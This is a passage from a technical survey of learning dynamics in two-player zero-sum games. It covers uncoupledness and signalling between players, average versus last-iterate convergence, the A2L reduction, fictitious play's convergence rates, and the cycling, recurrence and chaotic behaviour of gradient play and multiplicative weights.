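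A shared random number is harder to judge, because the players never communicate after the start. In one method from Fiegel and colleagues (2025), the players switch between exploring, when both run a learning algorithm, and exploiting, when both play its current recommendation. They have to switch together, so before play they draw a common number u between 0 and 1. Each player keeps a total that starts at u, adds the exploration probability to it each round, and explores whenever the total reaches or passes a new whole number. If the probability in round t is 1/√t, players with u = 0.3 explore in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 7 of the first eight, while players with u = 0.8 explore in rounds 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. If each player drew its own number, one could easily follow the first schedule and the other the second, and they would not explore together in rounds 3 to 8.

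The designer could avoid the shared draw by writing u = 0.3 into the rule. Both definitions allow such a fixed timetable, but both players would then explore in round 7 of every run, so the duality gap in that round could not be guaranteed to be small. With a random u, the chance of exploring in round t is 1/√t, so the expected gap shrinks as t grows.

The bandit definition forbids the shared number, but strong uncoupledness has no rule about it. Fiegel and colleagues (2025) concede that their players are "not truly uncoupled in the usual sense". A follow-up, *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026), calls the earlier method "a coupling of the players" and replaces it with one that needs only settings fixed in advance.

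Players can also coordinate closely without sharing anything but their experience. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) studies games that move between states. Both players see the state, and both can work out player 1's reward r because player 2 receives −r. They start with the same estimates of each state's value and apply the same formulas to the same numbers, so their estimates stay identical throughout. The strength of the regularisation, a term in the update that keeps strategies from becoming too extreme, also stays the same for both. The players revise these quantities once every state has supplied a fresh observation, which each can tell without communicating.

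Zhang adopts the setting of Cai and colleagues (2023), with private randomness and no shared seed, and the algorithm satisfies the bandit definition. The algorithm would not count as strongly uncoupled even with different feedback, because its formulas use both players' action counts. It also depends on the two payoffs being exact opposites, since separate noise in each player's payoff would make the two sets of estimates increasingly differ.

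Common payoffs also let players get around the ban on shared randomness. In noisy matching pennies, if both players toss fair coins, player 1 wins a prize with probability 1/2, and both players see whether player 1 won. Twenty rounds give them twenty random bits in common, enough to fix u to about one part in a million. They could therefore produce a shared seed from their own payoffs, which are all the bandit definition lets them see.

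### Signalling through play

Players can send much more than a random number, and with gradient feedback they can send a long message in one round. Suppose player 2 in matching pennies is playing b = 0.1 and wants to send the number 372. It plays b = 0.1000372 instead. Player 1 sees that heads would earn 0.2000744, halves it and reads 372 from the last digits. The message changes the duality gap by less than 0.0001. If player 1 did not know the payoff table, player 2 could first play two agreed reference strategies so that player 1 could work out the scale.

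Daskalakis and colleagues mention long messages in low-order digits as an example of cheating, but a step in the development of their own method works similarly. They start from an algorithm that a single computer would use to solve the game, and have the players supply each other with the numbers it needs by playing particular strategies at particular times. In step k, player 2 sometimes has to show player 1 the payoffs against an auxiliary strategy that may be far from equilibrium. To limit the damage, player 2 mixes only a small share of that strategy, 1/(k + 1)², into its main one.

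Suppose the main strategy is b = 0.1, the auxiliary one is b = 0.5 and k = 9, so the auxiliary strategy's share is 1/100. Player 2 plays 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.104, and player 1 sees a payoff of 0.208 for heads. Player 1 has already seen 0.2 against the main strategy, so it computes (0.208 − 0.99 × 0.2)/0.01 = 1, the payoff of heads against the auxiliary strategy. The numbers that pass between the players are ordinary payoffs that the next update needs, and neither player stores the table. This is a reasonable way to distinguish independent learning from hidden coordination, but the distinction depends on what the players use the numbers for. Daskalakis and colleagues acknowledge a degree of "careful choreography" in the result.

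*Let's be Honest* (Kangarshahi, Hsieh and colleagues, 2018) uses an open signalling scheme to combine two algorithms, one for opponents who follow the same method and another for opponents who may do anything.

Players can still signal to each other under bandit feedback, but only slowly. Suppose player 1 in noisy matching pennies shows heads for 100 rounds, while player 2 shows heads throughout to send a 1 or tails throughout to send a 0. Player 1 can expect about 67 prizes for a 1 and 33 for a 0, so it will misread the bit less than once in a thousand tries. Player 2 could use this code to report its actions in earlier rounds, which player 1 does not observe under bandit feedback. To make the signal less obvious, player 2 could show heads with probability 55% or 45% instead of 100% or 0%, but sending a bit with similar reliability would then take about 10,000 rounds.

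This is why Fiegel and colleagues (2025) call their own definition of uncoupledness "a bit informal". They forbid active communication between the players, but each player's losses depend on the other's actions, so a player can technically still send bits by choosing strategies artificially. A complete ban would have to separate strategies chosen to inform the opponent from those chosen to improve the player's own payoff or to learn. But both kinds are functions of the same past payoffs, and any player who responds to its payoffs reveals something about them.

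Fiegel and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on how fast such players can converge, using the narrower and exactly stated assumption that nobody ever observes the action that one of the players draws. Read literally, this includes the player who took it, so that player has nothing to communicate, whatever code it uses. The assumption is reasonable in the games used for the proof, which differ only in a small change to the payoffs, because that player's best strategy in all of them is to flip a fair coin and it has nothing to learn. It would be unreasonable in most other games, where players need to know what they did to learn from the result. The assumption allows a shared seed, so the limit also applies to players who have one.

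### What independence requires before and during play

Independent players can agree before play on a learning rule, roles, a step-size schedule, block lengths and starting values, provided that whoever sets these does not know which game the players will face. This rules out using the payoff table and, on the strictest reading, the opponent's number of actions. Once play begins, a player's next strategy may depend only on its own past strategies and actions, the feedback it has received, any states that both players see, and its own private random draws. The opponent can therefore influence that strategy only through the feedback and the shared states.

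None of these conditions prevents players from using payoffs as a code, so ruling that out requires examining how the algorithm uses them. One useful check is to see what happens when the opponent follows a different rule. The matrix-game algorithm of Cai and colleagues (2023) uses each payoff only as a measure of how well an action did, and its regret guarantee holds even against an adversary. The averaging method of Cai and colleagues (2025) processes payoffs as if the opponent were averaging too, so it needs a safeguard. Under gradient feedback, each player can track its own regret and switch to a standard no-regret algorithm if that regret grows larger than it could against an opponent using the same method.

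## What has to converge, and in what sense

Two independent players produce one pair of strategies per round. A theorem about the resulting sequence may describe the players' average payoff, the average of their strategies, the best pair so far or the current pair. A convergent rule has to bring the current pair to equilibrium, but many well-known results prove something weaker.

### Average payoffs and average strategies

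The average payoff is the easiest to control. Player 1's equilibrium strategy earns at least the value v per round against any opponent, so the best fixed strategy in hindsight earns at least that much. If player 1's average regret is ε₁, its average payoff is therefore at least v − ε₁. By the same argument, that payoff is at most v + ε₂, where ε₂ is player 2's average regret. So if both players are no-regret learners, the average payoff converges to v.

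We can infer little about the players' strategies from payoffs that match the game's value. In matching pennies, if player 1 always shows heads and player 2 chooses heads or tails with equal probability, player 1 earns exactly the value, 0, yet the duality gap is 1. A similar problem arises in games with states. Cai and colleagues (2023) note that the convergence proof for a decentralised Q-learning algorithm from 2021 covers only the players' estimates of each state's value, so their policies may still cycle.

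Average strategies tell us more, because their duality gap depends only on regret. Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the two players' strategies over T rounds, R₁ and R₂ the players' regrets, and S player 1's total payoff. Expected payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, so a fixed strategy x′ would have earned player 1 a total of T × u(x′, ȳ). By the definition of regret, the best such total is S + R₁:

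T × max over x′ of u(x′, ȳ) = S + R₁.

Player 2 pays whatever player 1 receives. Its best fixed strategy would have lowered the total payment from S to S − R₂:

T × min over y′ of u(x̄, y′) = S − R₂.

Subtracting the second line from the first removes S and leaves T times the duality gap on the left, so

gap(x̄, ȳ) = (R₁ + R₂) / T.

*Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games* (2022) gives the identity in this form. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) trace the result to Freund and Schapire's 1999 paper *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights*, and extend it to zero-sum games on networks, where each player faces several neighbours at once.

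Two rounds of matching pennies are enough to check it. As before, a and b are the players' deviations from a fair coin.

| | a | b | Player 1's payoff | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.6 |
| Round 2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.12 | 0.8 |
| Average strategies | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.5 |

Player 1 earned −0.04 in total. Showing heads throughout would have earned 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so its regret is 0.84. Player 2 could have held player 1 to −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2 by showing tails throughout, so its regret is 0.16. The regrets add up to 1, or 0.5 per round, which equals the gap of the average strategies.

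By the identity, any bound on the players' regrets also bounds the gap of their average strategies. When each player has two actions and uses multiplicative weights for 10,000 rounds, Freund and Schapire's bound on each player's average regret is about 0.012, so the gap is below 0.024. That bound falls like 1/√T. In *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences*, Rakhlin and Sridharan reduced the gap to the order of (log T)/T with an optimistic rule that uses the latest payoffs to predict the next ones.

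### Averages at equilibrium, play far from it

The players' average strategies can converge to equilibrium even if neither player ever uses a strategy close to it. In matching pennies, for example, if both players best-respond to the opponent's previous strategy, their play repeats every four rounds. After four rounds each player has shown heads twice, so both averages are fair coins and their gap is zero. After any number of rounds T, the gap of the averages is at most 2/T. But in every round both players show one side with certainty, so the gap of the strategies they play is always 2, the largest possible in this game.

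The best-response rule also loses every time to an opponent who alternates between heads and tails. But better rules can lack last-iterate convergence in zero-sum games too. Cai, Luo and colleagues point out that this is true of mirror descent and follow-the-regularised-leader, two large families of no-regret methods.

### Best, random and last iterates

*On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence…* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) defines two notions of convergence that lie between convergence of the average strategies and convergence of the current ones. Best-iterate convergence requires the smallest gap so far to shrink to zero. Random-iterate convergence requires the average gap so far to shrink to zero, which is the expected gap in a round picked at random. In the two-round example, the best iterate has a gap of 0.6, a random iterate 0.7 on average,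 and the last iterate 0.8.

If the last iterate converges, the average gap also tends to zero. Neither the smallest gap nor the gap of the average strategies can exceed the average gap (in the example, the average strategies have a gap of 0.5 and the average gap is 0.7). Average-iterate convergence does not guarantee best-iterate convergence. In the four-round cycle, for example, the smallest gap is still 2. Cai and colleagues (2023), however, use "best-iterate" for convergence of the average gap.

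Best-iterate convergence is of limited use to independent players, because they cannot tell which iterate was best. Under gradient feedback, player 1 can work out how much it could have gained by deviating in a given round, but the gap also includes player 2's possible gain, which player 1 does not see.

The three notions of convergence can have different rates, though until recently the distinctions seemed to matter little for speed. The rates are essentially the same for optimistic gradient descent–ascent, a standard method that moves each strategy in the direction of its forecast payoffs. Cai, Farina and colleagues found that the rates differ for optimistic multiplicative weights, the rule that Tsuchiya calls optimistic Hedge. They used games with two actions per player in which one equilibrium probability is close to a tiny number δ. In each of these games the current strategies eventually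 converge, but first the gap stays above a fixed constant for about 1/δ rounds.

Therefore, no single rate for the last iterate can cover all these games, and any single rate for the average gap can be no faster than 1/log T. Yet the best iterate has a common rate of T^(−1/6) in two-by-two games with a completely mixed equilibrium. Cai, Farina and colleagues call a bound "uniform" if it covers every game of a given size and "universal" if it may contain a constant that depends on the game. A universal bound is useful, but players who don't know their game can't use it to decide how long to wait.

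A bound on the sum of the squared gaps gives two kinds of convergence. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) looks for such a bound. If the squared gaps add up to at most C over an infinite run, the smallest gap in the first T rounds is at most √(C/T). The gaps must also tend to zero, because otherwise their squares would add up to infinity, but this argument gives no rate for the last iterate.

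### Why people want the last iterate

Players act on their current strategies, not on the average. If traders in a market swing from one extreme to the other for years, it helps them little that the average of their strategies looks like an equilibrium. Cai, Farina and colleagues add that convergence of the current strategies rules out recurrent and chaotic behaviour.

Averaging strategies can also be impractical. Lists of probabilities are easy to average, but a large game may require a neural network to represent a strategy, and Fiegel and colleagues note that nobody has a clear way to average such strategies. Averaging the networks' internal weights does not generally average the probabilities they produce. In a matrix game, a player could reproduce the average by storing every past network and drawing one at random each time it plays, but after 10,000 rounds it would have to store 10,000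 networks.

Last-iterate convergence also bounds dynamic regret, a more demanding measure that compares a player with the best action in each round separately, instead of with one fixed strategy. In any round, the two players' shortfalls against their best actions add up to the duality gap. If the gap in round t is at most c/t, neither player's dynamic regret over T rounds exceeds c(1 + ln T).

After 10,000 rounds of the four-round cycle, each player has zero ordinary regret but a dynamic regret of 10,000, because each has lost 5,000 rounds and the other side of the coin would have turned each loss of 1 into a gain of 1. Against an adversary, no rule can guarantee that dynamic regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but players can guarantee this if they follow the same convergent rule.

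### One equilibrium or the whole set

When a game has several equilibria, a vanishing gap shows only that the players approach the set of equilibria, not that they converge to one of them. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies has two buttons that both show heads. Any split of probability 1/2 between them is optimal, so player 1 could shift that probability back and forth forever without leaving equilibrium, and its strategy would never converge.

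Cai and colleagues (2023) define a convergent rule as one that brings the players to "a Nash equilibrium", but they prove bounds on the duality gap, which give convergence to the set of equilibria. That standard is more useful in zero-sum games, because requiring a single limit would exclude rules whose play approaches the set but drifts harmlessly along it.

Rates also depend on how we measure the error. Dong and colleagues (2024) proved a rate of T^(−1/4) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Fiegel and colleagues point out that this rate generally implies only T^(−1/8) for the gap. Ignoring constants, after 100 million rounds the divergence would be 0.01, but the gap could still be 0.1.

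### In expectation, with high probability or almost surely

A rule like multiplicative weights is deterministic under gradient feedback. A player's next strategy depends on random draws under bandit feedback, so the statement of a theorem has to specify how unlucky runs are treated.

Suppose two players in matching pennies are at equilibrium in each round t, except that with probability 1/√t, independently of other rounds, they both show one side for certain. The expected gap is 2/√t, which is 0.02 in round 10,000 and shrinks to zero. The root-mean-square gap, which gives more weight to large errors, is 0.2 in that round, ten times as large. About 200 bad rounds occur in the first 10,000, and with probability 1 there are infinitely many, so the strategies converge in expectation but not almost surely.

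Zhang sets a stronger standard. For every δ between 0 and 1, the gap must stay below a shrinking bound in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound can be looser for smaller δ, but the rule may not use δ. Such a rule also converges almost surely, since its chance of failing to converge is below every positive δ. The players with the occasional bad rounds do not meet this standard.

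The sense of convergence chosen affects what learners can achieve, as well as what a theorem means. When players receive only bandit feedback and cannot see their opponent's actions, the best achievable last-iterate rate is t^(−1/3) in expectation but t^(−1/4) with high probability, according to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games…* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026).

### A final round or every round

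Some last-iterate theorems cover only one round, whose number T the players know in advance. Cai, Luo and colleagues explain that this is easy to achieve, because the players can run any no-regret rule for T − 1 rounds, keep track of their average strategies, and play those averages in round T.

In matching pennies, even players who use the best-response rule can end at equilibrium if T is 10,001 and they both switch to tossing fair coins in the last round. They cycle for the first 10,000 rounds, with a gap of 2 in each. The last iterate is exactly at equilibrium, but each player's dynamic regret is 10,000.

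Real algorithms with final-round guarantees are less contrived than this. Many of them use regularisation to keep strategies from becoming too extreme. The regularised game is easier to learn, but its equilibrium is slightly off, so the designer chooses the amount of regularisation to balance speed against accuracy at round T. One of the bandit algorithms that Fiegel and colleagues propose works this way. Its bound in round t is T^(1/4)/√t, leaving out constants and logarithms. With T = 10,000, the bound is 0.1 in the final round and 0.2 in round 2,500, but before round 100 it is above 1 and therefore uninformative.

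An anytime guarantee holds at every round, with no final round fixed in advance. Online learning usually gets one from the doubling trick, which runs the algorithm for, say, 1,000 rounds, then restarts it for 2,000, then for 4,000. This works for regret because the early rounds after each restart make up a small share of the total. It does not work directly for the last iterate because each restart discards a good strategy and the gap rises again. Cai, Luo and colleagues found a problem in a 2023 proof that relied on doubling, and say that its rate holds only in some rounds. Gradually lowering the regularisation does give an anytime guarantee, but they cite a rate of only about T^(−1/4) for it.

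### Playing the average in every round

If playing the average once is cheap, the players might try playing it in every round. The obstacle is that they would then see payoffs against each other's averages, whereas the regret bound requires each learning algorithm to receive payoffs against the strategies that the other algorithm produces. The averaging method described earlier, the A2L reduction (average to last) of Cai, Luo and colleagues, recovers those payoffs by subtraction. In round t, each player does the following:

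1. It takes the next strategy xₜ from its learning algorithm but does not play it.
2. It plays the average x̄ₜ = (x₁ + … + xₜ)/t and sees a list ḡₜ of the payoffs of its actions.
3. It computes gₜ = t × ḡₜ − (g₁ + … + gₜ₋₁).
4. It gives gₜ to the learning algorithm as the payoffs for round t.

The hidden strategies are the same ones the two algorithms would have produced if the players had used them openly, and gₜ lists the payoffs against the opponent's hidden strategy. The proof is by induction. In round 1 the average is the hidden strategy itself, so g₁ is correct. Suppose both claims hold up to round t. Each algorithm has received the same payoffs as in open play, so it produces the same strategy for round t + 1. Since payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, the list a player sees in that round is the average of the payoffs against all t + 1 hidden strategies of the opponent. Multiplying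 by t + 1 gives their sum, and subtracting the t lists already recovered leaves the payoffs against the newest strategy.

The reduction accepts any learning algorithm, so the best-response rule can serve as an example. Both players again start on heads.

| Round | Hidden actions | Strategies played (a, b) | Player 1 sees for heads | Player 1 recovers | Gap of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads, heads | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
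| 2 | heads, tails | 1/2, 0 | 0 | 2 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 |
| 3 | tails, tails | 1/6, −1/6 | −1/3 | 3 × (−1/3) − (1 − 1) = −1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | tails, heads | 0, 0 | 0 | 4 × 0 − (1 − 1 − 1) = 1 | 0 |

In round 2, player 1 faces a fair coin, so heads and tails have the same expected payoff and it has no reason to change. But the recovered payoff of −1 shows that heads would have lost to player 2's hidden action, so player 1's algorithm switches to tails. The hidden actions repeat the usual cycle forever, but the gap of the strategies in play is at most 2/t in every round.

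The best-response rule succeeds here only because the game is symmetric. If matching on heads paid 3 instead of 1, the players would go through the same cycle and their averages would still approach heads half the time, but in equilibrium player 2 would show heads a third of the time. A guarantee for all games needs a hidden algorithm with low regret, and Cai, Luo and colleagues use optimistic multiplicative weights.

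Each player's regret under this algorithm has a bound with three parts: a fixed cost of (ln d)/η, where d is the player's number of actions and η the step size; an amount that grows as the player's payoffs change from round to round; and a deduction that grows as its own strategy changes. In self-play, one player's payoffs change only because the other's strategy does. If η is at most 1/2 and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the deductions therefore cover all the costs of changing payoffs. The two regrets together never exceed (ln d₁ + ln d₂)/η, however long the game lasts. Dividing by T bounds the gap of the hidden averages, and A2L makes those averages the strategies in play. With η = 1/2, the gap in every round T is at most

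2(ln d₁ + ln d₂) / T.

The bound in round 10,000 is about 0.0003 when each player has two actions and 0.003 when each has a thousand. In the two-action case, each player's dynamic regret over those 10,000 rounds is at most about 27. Earlier methods with an anytime rate of 1/T had bounds that grew as a power of the number of actions instead of its logarithm.

### Whether A2L counts as convergence

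The method meets the definitions of uncoupled learning and last-iterate convergence, because each player uses only its own payoffs and the strategies played approach the set of equilibria at a known rate, with a guarantee that holds at every round. It also provides two of the benefits people wanted from last-iterate convergence, since the players behave almost as equilibrium requires and their dynamic regret is small.

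A2L still computes averages, which Cai, Luo and colleagues list among its limitations, so it would be no easier to use with neural networks than the older methods. Fiegel and colleagues criticise one of their own methods for also computing averages, since avoiding them was a main reason for seeking last-iterate convergence.

Early mistakes also stay in the average. Suppose player 2 tosses a fair coin throughout, and player 1's hidden algorithm starts at a = 0.4 and reaches the equilibrium in round 2. In round 1,000 the strategies in play still have a gap of 0.0008, although the hidden strategies have had no gap since round 2. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* reports experiments in which averages converge more slowly than the last iterate for this kind of reason. A2L would not help a rule whose own current strategies converge quickly.

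The reduction depends on linear payoffs. If a payoff depended on the square of the opponent's choice, and the hidden choices were 0.1 and 0.3, the player would see 0.01 and then 0.04, the square of the average, 0.2. The player would then compute the second hidden payoff as 2 × 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.07 instead of the correct 0.09. Payoffs in matrix games are always linear, but those in many other zero-sum problems are not, and optimistic gradient methods can handle some of these. A2L also requires exact payoffs and an opponent who uses A2L. With bandit feedback its rate drops to about T^(−1/5), and against other opponents it needs the switch to a standard no-regret algorithm.

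Calling A2L convergent seems fair when it runs optimistic multiplicative weights inside, even though the learning takes place in a hidden sequence that need not converge. This version can be described as an ordinary learning rule with shrinking steps. The recovered payoffs up to round t add up to t × ḡₜ, so optimistic multiplicative weights can compute its next strategy from just the last two payoff lists the player saw. That strategy is roughly a smoothed best response to the opponent's current strategy, and it gets sharper as t grows. The player then moves 1/(t + 1) of the way towards it.

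## Why self-play cycles or moves away from equilibrium

In fictitious play, the oldest learning rule for zero-sum games, each player takes the single action in each round that would have done best against all the opponent's past actions. The frequencies of each player's past actions move in the same shrinking steps as in A2L, but towards an exact best response. The players never choose their actions at random according to these frequencies. George Brown introduced the rule in 1951, and *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (Robinson, 1951) proved that the frequencies approach the set of equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game.

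### Fictitious play in matching pennies

Let p be the number of times player 1 has shown heads minus the number of times it has shown tails, and let q be the same difference for player 2. Player 1 shows heads when q is positive and tails when q is negative. Player 2 wants to differ, so it shows tails when p is positive and heads when p is negative. Suppose each player shows heads when the opponent's difference is zero.

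Player 1 then shows heads for 3 rounds, tails for 7, heads for 11 and tails for 15, and each later run is four rounds longer than the one before. Player 2's first runs last 1, 5, 9 and 13 rounds. At round 10,000, player 1 is partway through a run of 283 rounds. The gap of the strategies in play is always 2, as it is under the best-response rule.

The gap of the frequencies is (|p| + |q|)/t, which shrinks over time. The total |p| + |q| usually stays the same, because one count moves away from zero as the other moves towards it. It grows only when a player is late to switch. For instance, at p = 0 and q = 4, player 2 faces a tie and shows heads once more, which takes the counts to 1 and 5. The total grows by 4 in each full cycle, and the cycles lengthen in proportion to it, so after t rounds it is about √(2t). The gap is therefore about √(2/t), or 0.014 in round 10,000.

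How ties are broken matters a great deal here. If a tied player always switched sides, |p| + |q| would stay at 2, the length of the runs would settle at four rounds, and the gap of the frequencies would be 2/t.

### Karlin's conjecture

Robinson's argument guarantees only a very slow rate. If the players have m and n actions, the gap of the frequencies falls at least as fast as t^(−1/(m + n − 2)). With ten actions each, halving that bound takes 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is t^(−1/2) in every game, in which case four times as many rounds would be enough to halve the bound.

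The conjecture is false, even for games without troublesome ties. In *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), Daskalakis and Pan refuted its strong form using a game in which each player has n actions and player 1 wins 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. They found a way of breaking ties that slows the rate to t^(−1/n), but it changes during play to slow convergence as much as possible. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono replied in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) that a more careful version of the conjecture was probably true, and proved Karlin's rate for the same game when each player breaks ties by a fixed order.

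Fictitious play can converge more slowly than t^(−1/2) even when no ties occur after the first round. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with ten actions per player, where the rate is only t^(−1/3). The game is built around three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the gap is proportional to the highest cumulative payoff of any action divided by the number of rounds. That payoff can rise only when the players switch actions. They repeat each action for longer and longer runs, so they switch less often, and after t rounds the payoff is only about √t. In Wang's game, play moves from one copy to the next, and the payoffs between copies cancel earlier progress, so each copy resumes with shorter runs and more switches. Ignoring constants, the kth visit to a copy lasts k² rounds and raises the highest payoff by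 k. After K visits, the payoff has reached K² in K³ rounds, so the gap is 1/K, or t^(−1/3).

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, showed that convergence can be much slower still. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player and a rate of exactly t^(−1/k), again with no ties after the first round. With 20 actions, halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds, and with 76 it takes 256 times as many. No single power of t therefore bounds the gap in every game. It is still unknown how slow the rate can get without ties for a given number of actions, and which games have Karlin's rate. Generalised rock-paper-scissors games do, if both players start the same way and break ties the same way.

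### Continuous time

The late switches disappear in continuous time. Players in matching pennies then switch the instant p or q crosses zero. Their actions still cycle, but |p| + |q| stays constant and the gap of the frequencies falls like 1/t. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) credits Christopher Harris with proving this rate for continuous-time fictitious play in 1998.

So do the strategies of players who adjust smoothly. Under replicator dynamics, which biologists use as a model of natural selection, the probability of an action grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the player's average payoff. It is what multiplicative weights becomes as the steps shrink to nothing. Let x and y be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads, so that x = 1/2 + a and y = 1/2 + b. In matching pennies,

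rate of change of x = 4x(1 − x)b,

rate of change of y = −4y(1 − y)a.

Player 1 moves towards whichever side player 2 favours, and player 2 moves away from whichever side player 1 favours. The product x(1 − x) therefore changes at a proportional rate of −8ab, and y(1 − y) at a proportional rate of +8ab. These cancel, so

x(1 − x)y(1 − y)

stays constant for as long as the game lasts. It is largest at equilibrium, where it equals 1/16, and play that starts anywhere else must stay on a loop around that point.

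From a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the product is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0504. The loop crosses the line b = 0 at a = 0.22, and the duality gap on it varies between about 0.44 and 0.64. Play keeps cycling even though both players have low regret. Under replicator dynamics, a player's total regret stays below a bound that does not grow with time, whatever the opponent does. For a player who starts at 70% heads, the bound is about 1.2.

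### Poincaré recurrence

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) shows that the loops in matching pennies are a case of a more general result about the continuous-time version of follow-the-regularised-leader. Under this rule, a player keeps a running total of each action's payoff and plays the mixed strategy that maximises total payoff minus a penalty for being extreme, called the regulariser. An entropy penalty gives replicator dynamics, and a penalty on squared probabilities gives a form of gradient play. The two players may use different regularisers.

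If the game has a completely mixed equilibrium, play under these rules is Poincaré recurrent, meaning that from almost every starting point it returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. A path that keeps returning close to a point away from equilibrium cannot converge to equilibrium.

The proof follows a small cloud of starting points in the space of differences between a player's running totals. How fast a player's totals change depends only on the opponent's strategy, so the Jacobian has zeros on its diagonal, as it did in Jordan's game, although here they come from the learning rule itself. As a result, the cloud can stretch and bend, but its volume stays the same. The cloud also stays within a bounded region, because a quantity like the product in matching pennies is conserved. A cloud of fixed volume in a bounded region cannot keep moving into new space, so it must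 eventually overlap the place where it started. Poincaré proved in 1890 that almost every point in the cloud returns in this way, and *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear modern statement. The theorem puts no limit on how long a return takes. In matching pennies it takes one loop, but in a large game it could take far longer than anyone would play.

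The quantity is conserved only when the game has a completely mixed equilibrium. Otherwise, it falls until the players almost never play the actions that have zero probability in every equilibrium. They then behave as if they were playing the smaller game without those actions, and usually cycle in it.

Fiez and colleagues let the payoffs vary periodically, as they might in a seasonal market, while the equilibrium stays fixed. Play is still recurrent, but in some of these games even the average strategies fail to approach equilibrium. Cycling alone therefore does not make the averages approach equilibrium, and the result for ordinary games depends on their payoffs being fixed.

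### Steps that spiral outwards

Real players adjust in rounds, which turns the loops into spirals. Take gradient play, where a player moves its strategy by a step size times the slope of its own payoff. In matching pennies player 1's payoff is 4ab, with slope 4b in a, and player 2's is −4ab, with slope −4a in b. If both move at once with a step size of 0.05, then

new a = a + 0.2b,

new b = b − 0.2a.

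Squaring and adding gives the new squared distance from equilibrium. The terms in ab cancel, which leaves

(a + 0.2b)² + (b − 0.2a)² = 1.04 × (a² + b²).

So each round multiplies the squared distance by 1.04, whatever the starting point. For the distance to grow from 0.1 to 0.5, its square must grow 25-fold, which takes ln 25 / ln 1.04 ≈ 82 rounds. Soon afterwards one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. The rule cuts short any step that would go past these limits, but every other step moves play further from equilibrium, so play keeps reaching the boundary.

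In continuous time, gradient play circles the equilibrium. A discrete step moves along the tangent to that circle, so it always ends farther from the equilibrium.

Players' average regret can go to zero even as their strategies move away from equilibrium. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) proves this for gradient play with a fixed step size in games with two actions per player.

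Multiplicative weights also moves outwards. With a step size of 0.1, one round from a = 0.2 and b = 0.1 takes player 1 from 70% heads to 70.8% and player 2 from 60% to 58.1%. The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y), which replicator dynamics would have kept at 0.0504, falls to 0.0503. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that play always moves outwards when a game has a completely mixed equilibrium. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that equilibrium, which in matching pennies rises exactly when the product falls. Play therefore drifts towards the boundary, where some action has a probability close to zero.

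Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, found the same result independently and measured how quickly play moves away. Each round, the distance from equilibrium grows by an amount roughly in line with how unequal the payoffs of a player's actions are. Those payoffs are all equal only at equilibrium, so play cannot come to rest anywhere else in the interior. It does not settle at one point of the boundary either. Cheung shows that when the completely mixed equilibrium is the only one and the steps are small enough, at least two probabilities keep falling below any given positive level and then recovering, forever.

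### Chaos

Two runs of multiplicative weights that start almost alike can drift apart. Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, measured this through the volume of the same kind of cloud that keeps its size in continuous time. In matching pennies with step size η, a round multiplies the area of a very small cloud by

1 + 16η² x(1 − x)y(1 − y).

At equilibrium, the area grows by a factor of 1 + η² each round, so with a step size of 0.1 it doubles in about 70 rounds. In every zero-sum game where the players' choices interact, the volume grows exponentially while play stays away from the boundary, provided the steps are small enough. Some neighbouring points must then separate exponentially too, and the distance between them doubles in on the order of 1/η² rounds. Cheung and Piliouras call this Lyapunov chaos and conclude that nobody can make a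 meaningful prediction about day-to-day play.

That conclusion seems too strong. Gradient play in matching pennies passes the same test, since each round multiplies the area of a cloud of points by 1.04 until the cloud reaches the edge. Yet every path is a regular spiral, and an error in the starting point grows by only 2% a round. Nearby paths do separate exponentially, but near equilibrium much of that separation is just the outward drift.

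Cheung and Piliouras cite simulations that give better evidence of erratic play. Sato and colleagues found chaotic paths in some variants of rock-paper-scissors under replicator dynamics, where time is continuous and play has no outward drift. Galla and Farmer found chaos under several learning rules in random games where the players' interests conflict. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) later used volume arguments to prove a version of the drift to extremes for almost all zero-sum games, although standard rock-paper-scissors does not meet the proof's conditions.

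### Smaller steps and other regularisers

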